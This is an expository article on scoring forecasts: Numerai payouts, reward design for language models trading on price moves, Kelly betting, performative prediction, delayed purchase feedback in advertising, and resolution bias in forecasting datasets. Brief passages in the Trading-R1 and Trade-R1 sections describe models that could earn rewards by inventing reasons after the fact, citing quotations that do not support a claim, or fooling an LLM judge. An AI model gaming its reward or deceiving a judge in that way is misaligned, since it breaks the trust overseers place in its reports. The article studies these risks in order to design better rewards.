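Participants can now also earn up to 200% of their stake in a round but still cannot lose more than 100%, which somewhat rewards risk. A submission with equal chances of a weighted score of +1.8 and −1.8 would average zero without limits, but with these limits it earns an average of 40% of the stake. The difference in limits matters only to participants whose scores swing that widely.

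A 60-day round takes about twelve weeks to produce a final score, so the first results under the new formula should arrive around the end of January 2027. Until then, participants see a provisional score each day, based on the returns so far. Numerai's *New Target for Payouts and Data V5.2* announced another target for rounds from January 2026, the first change of target since April 2023. Models built for one target may not suit the next, and participants have to wait about twelve weeks for final scores to find out.

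A longer window gives a clearer signal if the forecast stays useful for long enough. Suppose a rating predicts a small extra return on every day of the window. Over 60 days the extra return is three times as large as over 20, while the random variation grows only by the square root of three, so the signal in each round is about 1.7 times as clear. If the rating stops being useful after 20 days, the other 40 add only noise, and the signal is less clear by the same factor. The longer window therefore favors forecasts that stay useful for longer.

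Even for a slow-acting forecast, 60-day rounds do not provide more evidence per year than 20-day rounds. Each 60-day round is clearer, but the gain is cancelled because a year has room for about 13 separate 20-day windows and only four 60-day ones. Numerai opens a new round every trading day, but consecutive rounds share 59 of their 60 days. If a participant's ratings change little, the roughly 250 rounds in a year provide about as much evidence as four or five independent ones. The one-year average that determines a model's rank on Numerai's leaderboard is therefore much noisier than an average of 250 independent rounds would be.

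Because rounds overlap, participants divide their money among 64 open rounds at once. In *Payout anomaly on recent rounds*, a thread on Numerai's forum, a participant works through a round with a CORR of 0.016 and an MMC of 0.011. Under the August formula, that round would earn 21% on its own stake but only about 0.3% on the participant's total stake. A participant can lose at most 1.6% of the total in one round. But a bad month for their approach would hurt dozens of open rounds together, so total losses could be much larger.

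Numerai also planned to penalize changes in ratings from round 1399, opening on November 14. The penalty depends on churn, a measure of how much the ratings, after removal of the known characteristics, differ from those in up to five recent rounds. If churn is c, the participant keeps this fraction of any gain:

the smaller of 1 and 2 / (1 + e^(10(c − 0.1))).

At a churn of 0.1 or less there is no deduction, and at 0.2 the participant keeps 54% of any gain. Losses stay the same. A stable combined model presumably saves the fund trading costs. But the penalty can make it more profitable to respond only partly to news, whereas a proper score rewards forecasters for responding fully. The penalty also makes successive rounds more alike, so each new round adds even less evidence about whether the model works.

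## Training language models on price moves

Numerai and the organizers of M6 score forecasts from models that other people built. Developers can also use price moves to train a language model. Of three recent projects that do this, one rewards the model for a correct label for the next day, another for a correct rating for the next few weeks, and the third for a profitable portfolio.

### Rewarding the right label

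In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to forecast Bitcoin. The model uses daily prices, trading volumes and technical indicators (formulas that summarize past trading) to predict whether the next day will be bullish, bearish or "consolidation", meaning little change. They first fine-tuned it on past labels, then trained it using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

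The trained model was significantly more accurate than the untrained one, but it earned less in simulated trading. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignores risk and the size of price moves. Suppose Bitcoin has a 55% chance of rising 1% tomorrow and a 45% chance of falling 3%. "Bullish" is the answer most likely to earn the reward, but buying would lose 0.8% on average. Or suppose Bitcoin has a 45% chance of staying flat, a 40% chance of rising 3% and a 15% chance of falling 3%. The answer most likely to earn the reward is now "consolidation", which gives no reason to trade, although buying would gain 0.75% on average.

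The paper also calls this reward hacking, but the model learned the task its designers set without needing to exploit a loophole. That task was different from making money. The size of the loss is less informative, because a few days of large price moves can determine the total return on Bitcoin. In M6, accuracy also had almost no link to portfolio results, though for partly different reasons.

### Ratings adjusted for volatility

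Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, built a reward that does take account of the size of a move. Their model, based on Qwen3-4B, reads news, company accounts, prices and economic data, writes an investment analysis, and ends with one of five ratings from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The correct rating for each asset and day comes from later prices, in five steps:

1. Smooth the daily prices with a moving average that gives recent days more weight.
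2. Calculate the return on the smoothed price over 3, 7 and 15 days.
3. Divide each return by the standard deviation of such returns over a 20-day window.
4. Add up the three results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.
5. Rank the asset's days by this total. The top 15% become "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", the next 38% "hold", the next 12% "sell" and the lowest 3% "strong sell".

Suppose the three returns are 2%, 3% and 4%, and their standard deviations are 2%, 4% and 5%. The adjusted returns are 1, 0.75 and 0.8, and the weighted total is 0.835. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a volatile share from receiving all the extreme ratings.

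The cutoffs come from each asset's own record, so 47% of its days count as "buy" or "strong buy" whatever the price did. If a share fell for most of the period, some of its "buy" days would be days before a smaller fall than usual. Xiao and colleagues defend the tilt toward buying by arguing that the share prices of large, solid companies tend to rise in the long run.

Step 2 also has a discrepancy. The text describes returns over the following days, but the printed algorithm compares each day's smoothed price with an earlier one. Labels calculated that way would measure moves that had already happened, and the model could read most of them from the 15 days of prices in its input.

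The reward depends on both the model's rating and the correct one.

| Model's rating | Correct: strong sell | Sell | Hold | Buy | Strong buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sell | 1 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −2 | −2.25 |
| Sell | 0.75 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Hold | −1.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Buy | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Strong buy | −2 | −1.5 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

A near miss in the right direction still earns 0.75, so the model loses little by confusing "buy" with "strong buy". The penalties for "hold" are meant to stop the model from avoiding decisions, but they are too large. A trader with no idea of the direction should stay out, but the reward favors a bet even then. If "buy" and "sell" are equally likely to be correct, "buy" earns −0.125 on average and "hold" earns −1.

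Xiao and colleagues say they penalize false optimism more heavily than false pessimism, but the matrix as labeled does the reverse in the most extreme case, with −2.25 for a mistaken "strong sell" and −2 for a mistaken "strong buy". Perhaps they swapped the rows and columns. This affects what a model would learn if it knew only how common each label is. With the printed matrix, the best constant answer is "buy", at about −0.06. With rows and columns swapped, "hold" is slightly better than "buy", at −0.175 against −0.188.

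The test covers five large technology companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from June to August 2024.

| Model | Average return over six assets | Worst asset | Best asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading-R1 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 1.8% | −2.4% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.5% | −0.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-4B | −1.1% | −2.9% | 1.3% |

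Three months of trading in six assets is too little evidence to show trading skill. Trading-R1 is designed to hold positions for about a week, so the test contains only about 13 separate periods, and the six assets tend to move together. Xiao and colleagues also report Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above a safe interest rate by its standard deviation. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2, so even Trading-R1's highest, 2.72 on Nvidia, is less than two standard errors above zero. All the baselines are language models, so the test does not show whether Trading-R1 beat holding the shares. The training data also include later months for the same companies, which makes leakage possible.

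The training set also covers only about 5,000 combinations of asset and day. Each appears in 20 versions with the same outcome, for a total of roughly 100,000 examples.

Trading-R1 also earns rewards for organizing its analysis well and for backing each claim with a quotation and a source. The evidence reward depends only on whether a quotation and a source appear in the right format, so a model could earn it with a quotation that does not support the claim. In an earlier version, Xiao and colleagues combined the rewards for format and market results from the start, and training became unstable, so they now introduce them in stages.

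### Rewarding returns and checking the reasons

In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) also check the content of the evidence. They train Qwen3-8B to pick Chinese shares from a daily news summary. The reward is the return on its picks over the next ten days, minus the return of the CSI 300 share index and trading costs. They worry that a model trained with this reward alone will become a "momentum machine" that memorizes which shares rose during the training period, recommends them regardless of the news, and invents reasons afterward. This could look like skill as long as the same shares kept rising.

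To prevent this, a program finds the passages in the input about the chosen shares. A second language model then scores how well the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the decision fits the evidence. The average of the three scores, s, runs from 0 to 1. Finding the passages first cuts the second model's input from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000.

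Sun and colleagues try two ways of combining s with the return r:

fixed bonus: reward = r + 2s

scaled return: reward = r(0.5 + s) if r is positive, and r(2 − s) otherwise.

The next table gives the rewards for gains and losses of four percentage points.

| Return and reasoning | Return only | Fixed bonus | Scaled return |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, fully supported | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| +4, unsupported | 4 | 4 | 2 |
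| −4, fully supported | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| −4, unsupported | −4 | −4 | −8 |

Good reasoning always adds 2 under the fixed bonus, so a large lucky gain can outweigh it. Under the scaled return, the value of good reasoning grows with the size of the gain or loss. Multiplying r by s would not work, because weak reasoning would shrink the penalty for a loss. When Sun and colleagues tried this multiplication, the average s was 0.711 for profitable picks and 0.578 for losing ones. With the scaled return, the average for losing picks was 0.966.

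However, the scaled return rewards risk once the reasoning is good. When s is 1, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and leaves losses unchanged, so a pick that is equally likely to beat the index by ten points or trail it by ten has an expected return of zero but an average reward of 2.5. *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in a related system that selects formulas for ranking shares. Its reward shrinks gains and enlarges losses by the same proportion when the reasoning is poor, and counts them equally when the reasoning is flawless.

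Sun and colleagues trained the models on data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested them on the next four months. They also tested the models on US shares, which were not in the training data.

| Model | Return, China | Sharpe ratio | s | Return, US | Sharpe ratio | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 17.9% | 3.31 | | 10.4% | 2.42 | |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 2.79 | 0.90 | 16.9% | 2.18 | 0.77 |
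| Return only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 0.44 | 12.6% | 1.71 | 0.66 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4% | 3.07 | 0.96 | 11.4% | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| Scaled return | 37.8% | 3.04 | 0.97 | 15.3% | 1.95 | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone ruined the reasoning, and both combined rewards repaired it without lowering returns in China. But those versions were trained to maximize s, so s is not an independent measure of their reasoning. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might teach a model to fool the judge.

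The evidence that training improves investing is weak. In the US, the untrained model earned more than every trained version, although its lead over the scaled-return version was smaller than the variation between runs. In both markets, the index had a higher Sharpe ratio than any of these models. In China, the index's largest fall from a peak was about 4%, compared with 12% for the scaled-return version. The models therefore earned more than a rising market partly by taking more risk.

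### When profit is a good score

Profit depends on the size of the bet as well as the forecast, so the betting rule determines whether profit rewards honest forecasting. Suppose a contract costs m and pays $1 if an event happens, where the event's true chance is q and the forecast is p.

If the trader buys one contract whenever p is above m, the expected profit is q − m for any such p. Like a reward for being on the right side of 50%, this profit does not teach a model how confident to be. If the trader instead buys p − m contracts (selling when the number is negative), the expected profit is (p − m)(q − m). This keeps growing as the forecast moves further from the price in the right direction, so it rewards exaggeration. Charging the trader (p − m)²/2 for risk solves the problem, because

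(p − m)(y − m) − (p − m)²/2 = ½[(m − y)² − (p − y)²].

The right-hand side is half of the forecaster's Brier advantage over the market.

The log score arises from a rule that J. L. Kelly published in 1956, which picks the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) gives this stake as a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of the bettor's wealth. With a forecast of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, the bettor stakes 20%. Wealth is then multiplied by 1.2 after a win, which is p/m, and by 0.8 after a loss, which is (1 − p)/(1 − m). The logarithm of that factor is the forecaster's log score minus the market's, on every single bet. Averaging over outcomes gives

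expected growth = q log(p/m) + (1 − q) log((1 − p)/(1 − m)),

the two-outcome case of a formula in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015). It is highest when p = q. For a true chance of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, it works out as follows.

| Forecast | Stake | Expected profit, as a share of wealth | Expected growth in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 2% | 0.015 |
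| 60% | 20% | 4% | 0.020 |
| 70% | 40% | 8% | −0.002 |
| 80% | 60% | 12% | −0.085 |

Expected profit keeps rising as forecasts become more overconfident, but the growth rate of wealth turns negative before the forecast reaches 70%. A trainer who wants honest forecasts should therefore reward the logarithm of wealth rather than profit.

Trading costs weaken the link. If the contract costs 51 cents instead of 50, the best growth rate falls from 0.020 to 0.016. For an event with a true chance of 52%, it falls by three quarters, from 0.0008 to 0.0002. If both sides of the bet cost a cent extra, all forecasts between 49% and 51% lead to no trade, so they all earn the same profit of zero.

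Risk limits can also remove a model's incentive to report honest forecasts. Wang and colleagues bet a quarter of the Kelly stake, a common precaution because the forecast may be wrong. This is equivalent to moving the forecast three quarters of the way toward the price. At a price of 50%, a forecast of 60% leads to the bet that full Kelly would make at 52.5%. If growth under this rule were the training reward, a model that believed 60% would maximize its expected reward by reporting 90%. If full Kelly stakes were instead capped at 5% of wealth, every forecast above 52.5% would receive the same reward. It is safer to score the forecast itself and apply the limits only when trading.

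Results also depend on luck. Even with the right forecast and the right stake, growth in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.20 per bet, ten times its average. A forecaster needs about 390 independent bets before the expected growth reaches twice its standard error, and has a 37% chance of having lost money after ten.

Rewarding profit also favors contracts that resolve sooner. A contract with an expected return of 20% is worth ten times as much per month if it resolves in 30 days rather than 300. Wang and colleagues rank possible trades by return relative to time. A proper score gives the same forecast equal credit however long the contract takes to resolve.

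They then tested how much the betting rule matters, by applying several rules to the same archive of forecasts for Polymarket.

| Betting rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| Stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 each, after filtering out risky trades | 42 | −4.7% |
| Quarter-Kelly stakes, after the same filtering | 42 | +15.9% |

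Betting more on larger edges did very badly at first, probably because a forecaster who disagrees unusually strongly with the market is often wrong. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329 overall and 0.258 on the filtered trades, both worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The 15.9% return is therefore no evidence of accurate forecasting, and with 42 trades, some of them unresolved, it may be mostly luck. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which six leading language models traded on Kalshi for 57 days and each lost between 16% and 31%.

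Good forecasts can lose money too. In Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), language models were given newspaper front pages a day early, with the market news blacked out, and bet on US shares and bonds. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the direction right 55.3% of the time but lost almost half its money. Its daily return averaged 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 53.3%. Compound growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, which here is about −6% a day. When Elm Wealth told the model to use the firm's book on bet sizing, its accuracy barely changed, but it made much smaller bets and finished with a gain of about 30%.

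### When the forecast changes the outcome

All these calculations assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. But if a widely followed model rates a share "strong buy", its followers may push up the price that later determines the model's reward.

Suppose that a published forecast of p makes an event's chance 0.3 + 0.5p. Only a forecast of 60% is self-consistent, since it makes the chance exactly 60%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80% and has an expected loss of only 0.20, although it is wrong by 20 percentage points. In general, the expected loss is

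(p − chance)² + chance × (1 − chance) = 0.30 − 0.10p,

so it falls steadily until the forecast reaches 100%. The forecaster gains by making the event more predictable, and that gain outweighs the penalty for inaccuracy. The log score reduces the problem because it punishes false certainty so heavily, but the best forecast is still about 82%, which makes the true chance only 71%.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast can influence the outcome in a way that makes the forecaster prefer another report to the only one that matches the chance it creates. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best report, meaning the one with the highest expected score, almost never matches the chance it creates unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. For yes-or-no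 questions under the Brier score, the mismatch is at most half the strength of the influence, or 25 percentage points when each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the chance. In simulations with five outcomes and random patterns of influence, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can make the mismatch as small as desired, provided the influence has a known limit. One such rule comes from the curve e^(Kp), using the tangent construction from the first section. The best report then differs from the resulting chance by the strength of the influence divided by K. With K = 50, the best report in the example is 62%, and the chance is 61%. But this rule penalizes a small misreport near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%, so training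 would do little to make a model's forecasts accurate near 50%. They prove that every rule that keeps the mismatch this small has similarly uneven penalties. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small, so this remedy doesn't work for M6's five categories or a full price distribution.

Even a self-consistent forecast can do harm. In one example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether depositors withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The special rule still makes the forecaster prefer either the highest or the lowest of these.

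Another remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. The trainer publishes a forecast, observes the resulting outcomes, and trains the next forecast to match them as if they were fixed. In the first example, forecasts that start at 50% move to 55%, then 57.5%, and approach 60%. In the bank example, though, starting at 55% leads to 10% and starting at 65% leads to 90%, so the result depends on the starting forecast. Training on events that have already resolved also removes the incentive to influence them, but it does not make the model's later public forecasts self-consistent.

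*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in that model. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that prediction market prices settle close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight, but a trader large enough to move the price has the original incentive again.

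## Learning while outcomes are still pending: purchases after an advertisement

An advertising system forecasts the chance that a click will lead to a purchase, and uses the forecast to decide how much to bid for the ad space. It learns of a purchase as soon as one happens, which may be minutes or weeks after the click. It can be sure that there was no purchase only when the period in which the advertiser counts purchases, often 30 days, is over. The delay therefore depends on the outcome, whereas a share's ten-day return becomes known after ten days whether it is good or bad. Ads, prices and customers change while the advertising system waits for outcomes, so it has to keep learning during that time.

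### "No purchase yet" is not "no purchase"

Suppose 20% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase, and purchases arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day, so that each day about a tenth of the remaining buyers make theirs. After t days, the share of clicks with a purchase is

0.2 × (1 − e^(−0.1t)).

The share of clicks followed by a purchase is 7.9% after five days, 12.6% after ten and 19.0% after 30. A model trained on five-day-old clicks, with every missing purchase counted as a "no", will learn to forecast 7.9%. A strictly proper scoring rule does not help, because 7.9% is the correct chance of a purchase within five days, and the rule rewards that forecast even when the goal is to predict purchases over a longer period.

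If a purchase is worth $50, each click is worth $10, but the system will estimate its value at $3.93 and lose auctions it should win. The error also varies between products. If another product has the same 20% rate but its purchases come ten times as soon after the click, 19.9% of its clicks will show a purchase after five days, so the system will favor products that people buy quickly.

### Waiting for the window to close

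The simplest remedy is to leave a click out of training until its 30 days are over. The labels are then nearly complete, but even the newest describe clicks from a month ago. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (Gao and Yang, 2022) reports that 58.7% of purchases in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo came on the first day, so most of the waiting is for a minority of buyers.

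The wait also has to apply to both buyers and non-buyers. If the system trains on every click whose outcome is known, it includes recent buyers but leaves out recent non-buyers, who might still buy. In the example, with 60 days of steady traffic, 28.7% of the clicks in such a dataset would have led to a purchase. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in Criteo data where 4.93% of ad views led to a purchase within 12 days. An ordinary neural network trained on known outcomes missed the actual rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, because its training data contained too high a share of buyers.

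Their own method waits in stages. It divides the 12 days into four periods and forecasts, for each period, the chance of a purchase given that there has been none before. The part of the model that handles the first period can train on a click as soon as that period ends, and only the last part has to wait the full 12 days. If the four chances are h₁ to h₄, then

chance of a purchase = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄).

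In the running example, the three periods end after 5, 10 and 30 days. The chances for these periods are 7.9%, 5.2% and 7.3%, which combine to the correct 19.0%.

The staged method, which also learned from clicks on the ads, reduced the average miss to 0.3 percentage points. It lowered the log loss (the log score with its sign changed, so lower is better) from 0.136 to 0.122. Nearly all of this gain came from correcting the overall level of the forecasts. When Tejera Vicente and colleagues shifted all of the ordinary network's forecasts by one constant on the log-odds scale, its log loss also fell to 0.122, though they chose the constant using outcomes that a live system would not yet have had. The staged forecasts were still slightly too high in most periods, perhaps because a purchase is counted immediately while a non-purchase is counted only when its period ends.

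### Modeling the delay

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, found a way to learn from recent clicks without treating them as settled. The model forecasts both the chance q that a click will ever lead to a purchase and the rate λ at which purchases arrive. Training maximizes the probability of what the system has seen so far:

purchase after d days: q × λe^(−λd)

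no purchase after t days: (1 − q) + q × e^(−λt).

The second line adds the chance that the person will never buy to the chance that they will buy later. In the example, a click with no purchase after five days still has a 13% chance of leading to one, so it counts as 13% of a "yes" and 87% of a "no". After 30 days it counts as about 1% of a "yes". These weights come from the model's own estimates, so its errors can feed back into its training, as in temporal-difference learning.

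A low purchase rate and slow purchases can look the same at first. With a q of 10% and a λ of 0.31, 7.9% of clicks would also show a purchase after five days. The model can separate the two cases only by the timing of the purchases. Of the purchases made in the first five days, 24% happen on the first day if λ is 0.1, and 34% if it is 0.31.

This works only if the assumed shape of the delay is right. In the Criteo data, 58.7% of purchases came on the first day, and fitting Chapelle's exponential curve to that figure implies that 99.8% will have arrived within a week. But Gao and Yang report that later purchases were spread evenly over a long period, which would leave about a third of all purchases still to come after a week. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, estimated the shape from the data and got better forecasts than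 the exponential model on a real dataset. Delays also differ between advertisers and change over time, as Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) at Google point out in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*.

### Correcting the record as purchases arrive

A system that updates continuously can instead record every click as a "no" and add a "yes" when a purchase arrives. The original "no" stays in the data, so if 20 of 100 clicks lead to purchases, the model trains on 100 noes and 20 yeses and learns to forecast 20/120, or 16.7%. The system can correct this by converting the model's forecast b to b/(1 − b), which is 20% here. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) compares five loss functions for this kind of training.

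The correction is reliable only while traffic is steady. If the number of clicks doubles overnight, the noes double immediately, but most of the day's purchases still come from earlier clicks. The data then contain 200 noes for every 20 yeses, and the corrected forecast drops to 10% even though customers are as likely to buy as before. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes that methods for handling delayed outcomes often assume a stable pattern of delays, which a promotion can disrupt.

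*Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents IF-DFM, a method that adjusts the model instead of adding to the data. When a late purchase arrives, IF-DFM estimates how it would have changed the model's parameters and applies that change directly, which avoids full retraining.

### Separating whether from when

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a method that the Chinese technology company Kuaishou now uses for all traffic in one of its advertising systems. It rests on the identity

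chance of a purchase within an hour = chance within 30 days × share of those purchases that come within an hour.

One part of the model forecasts the chance that a click leads to a purchase within 30 days, and a smaller part estimates the share of those purchases made within the first hour. An hour after each click, the system multiplies the two estimates, compares the result with whether a purchase has happened yet, and uses the difference to train only the first part. Purchases train only the second part, whenever they arrive. The first part can therefore learn from clicks an hour old without mistaking a late buyer for a non-buyer, provided the estimated share is right.

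Estimating the share is difficult because today's purchases come from clicks on different days, and some days have more clicks than others. Suppose half of all buyers purchase after one day and half after ten. There were 1,000 clicks ten days ago and 3,000 yesterday, and 20% of each group will buy. Today then brings 100 purchases from the older clicks and 300 from the newer ones, so it looks as if 75% of buyers purchase after one day. Li and colleagues correct for this using the model's earlier forecasts. Those forecasts were for 200 eventual purchases from the older clicks and 600 from the newer ones. Today's purchases are half of the forecast total for each group, so the two delays are estimated to be equally common.

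The experiments used 15.6 million clicks from Criteo, of which 22.7% led to a purchase within 30 days, and 174 million from an industrial dataset, of which 0.64% did. Each method first trained on 30 days of clicks. Over the next 30 days, it updated every hour and forecast whether the following hour's clicks would lead to purchases. The table shows how much of the performance gap between a model trained on uncorrected one-hour labels and one given the final outcomes in advance each method closed. FSIW corrects the labels' bias by weighting training examples differently, and MISS combines forecasts based on several observation periods.

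| Method | Log loss, Criteo | Gap closed, Criteo | Gap closed, industrial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected labels | 0.3996 | 0% | 0% |
| Chapelle's delay model | 0.3970 | 24% | 5% |
| FSIW | 0.3950 | 43% | 29% |
| IF-DFM | 0.3924 | 68% | 62% |
| MISS | 0.3922 | 70% | 69% |
| TWICE | 0.3901 | 90% | 90% |
| Final outcomes in advance | 0.3890 | 100% | 100% |

The whole gap on the Criteo data is 0.011, which is surprisingly small. Even if 59% of purchases came within the first hour, a model that treated the labels as final should lose about 0.03. The initial training may have kept the uncorrected model's forecasts from falling that far.

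The live test is more persuasive. For eight days, Li and colleagues tested TWICE against the existing system, which already corrected for delay, on 10% of traffic, and then waited for the 30-day windows to close. With TWICE, revenue was 1.9% higher and purchases were 2.1% higher. The ratio of forecast to actual purchases improved from 0.961 to 0.990.

### What delay costs in theory

Theorists study a simpler problem, in which a forecaster makes n forecasts in turn and learns each outcome d rounds late. They measure performance by regret, which is the total reward of the best fixed predictor, chosen with hindsight, minus the forecaster's total reward. Suppose an algorithm keeps its regret below f(n) when there is no delay. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, run d + 1 copies of such an algorithm in rotation. If outcomes arrive two rounds late,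 three copies take turns, and each knows its last outcome by the time its next turn comes. No copy experiences a delay, but each learns from only a fraction of the outcomes, so

regret ≤ (d + 1) × f(n/(d + 1)).

In many problems f(n) is proportional to √n, so a delay of d rounds multiplies the bound by √(d + 1). A delay of 99 rounds makes the bound ten times as large, and the forecaster needs 100 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. The rotation is the best possible in the worst case if the original algorithm is, because an opponent who chooses the outcomes can keep them the same for d + 1 rounds and change them just as the forecaster learns what they were.

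*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends the bound to varying delays by replacing d with the largest number of outcomes pending at once. The paper also shows that delay does much less harm when the outcomes come from a stable random source. Old outcomes are then as informative as new ones, so delay adds an amount to the regret that depends on the number of pending outcomes, instead of multiplying the regret.

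That milder result assumes that the delay does not depend on the outcome. With purchases it does, since a "yes" arrives when the person buys and a "no" arrives only when the window closes. This is why a naive count of purchases is inaccurate even with unlimited clicks and customers whose behavior never changes.

### Questions that can resolve yes early

Forecasting questions have the same asymmetry. "Will this happen by June 30?" can resolve yes in February but cannot resolve no until the end of June. In advertising, counting pending outcomes as noes makes the purchase rate look too low. Researchers who collect forecasting questions usually leave out the pending ones, which makes the share of yes answers look too high.

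Suppose 1,000 questions opened on January 1 with a deadline of June 30, and another 1,000 opened the same day with a deadline of December 31. Each event has a 20% chance of happening by its deadline, spread evenly over the period. By the end of June, the first set has produced 200 yeses and 800 noes, and the second has produced 100 yeses and no noes. Among the resolved questions, 27% are yeses. A forecaster who correctly gave 20% for each question seems to have forecast too low, and a model trained on the resolved questions will learn to predict 27%. Counting the open questions as noes would give 15%, which is too low.

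Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. The forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines after the data were collected, but including them raised the share of questions that resolved yes at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

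A model that knows roughly when its test takes place can also exploit early resolution. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The traveler can already know the answer only if it is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, have answers that can be inferred this way. Other questions lean toward no, such as "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", which could resolve no at any time but yes only from 2026.

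A dataset can avoid the bias if its builders follow three rules:

1. Start from all the questions that were asked, including those still open.
2. Keep a question only if its deadline has passed, even if it resolved long before. In the example, this leaves the 1,000 June questions with their 200 yeses.
3. Choose forecast dates by counting forward from the day a question opened, not back from the day it resolved.

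The third rule matters because a forecast date set by counting back from the resolution can reveal the answer. The organizers of *The Autocast Competition*, a contest for AI forecasters, agreed with a participant that a date long before a question's deadline was some evidence that the answer was yes. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) likewise warns against analyzing forecasts by how long before the event people made them.

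These rules do not help if the questions come from news about what happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a generated question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. They trained a small language model from 2021 on one such dataset without giving it any news. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, apparently from the wording alone.

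In live contests, early resolution can also reward exaggerated forecasts, as in the earlier example of the minister who might resign. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) reports that forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 were broadly consistent with this incentive.

Keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed also excludes long-range ones. A dataset of questions asked over the past year cannot include any with a two-year deadline. Lehmann prefers to ask for a separate probability for each period, much as the staged advertising method does, because each period can then be scored when it ends. In 2008 the US Geological Survey forecast the chance of earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. For one area, it put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%, and one of magnitude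 7.1 struck there in 2019. Nobody can fully score the 30-year forecasts until 2038. If the forecasts had given a probability for each year, researchers could already score every year that has passed, including in areas that had no earthquake.

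## Questions whose answers come too late: scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Researchers can start scoring a 30-year forecast early if it includes a probability for each year, but some questions have no such intermediate outcomes. Nobody will know until 2100 whether humanity survives the century, or ever observe how many people would have died in 2020 under a policy the government did not adopt. A sponsor can still compare such forecasts with other forecasts. Mantic's reward partly does this by mixing the outcome with a reference forecast, and the benchmark ForecastBench scores open market questions against the current market price. Reciprocal scoring, self-resolving markets and consistency checks use no outcome.

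### Paying forecasters to predict one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate. Everyone answers the same questions, and each forecaster earns more the closer their answers are, in squared distance, to the other team's median.

Under this rule, a forecaster does best by stating what they expect the other team's median to be. If they expect the other team to be right on average, this is also their honest estimate of the truth. The argument for honesty depends on that expectation, which Karger and colleagues try to create by recruiting people known for accuracy.

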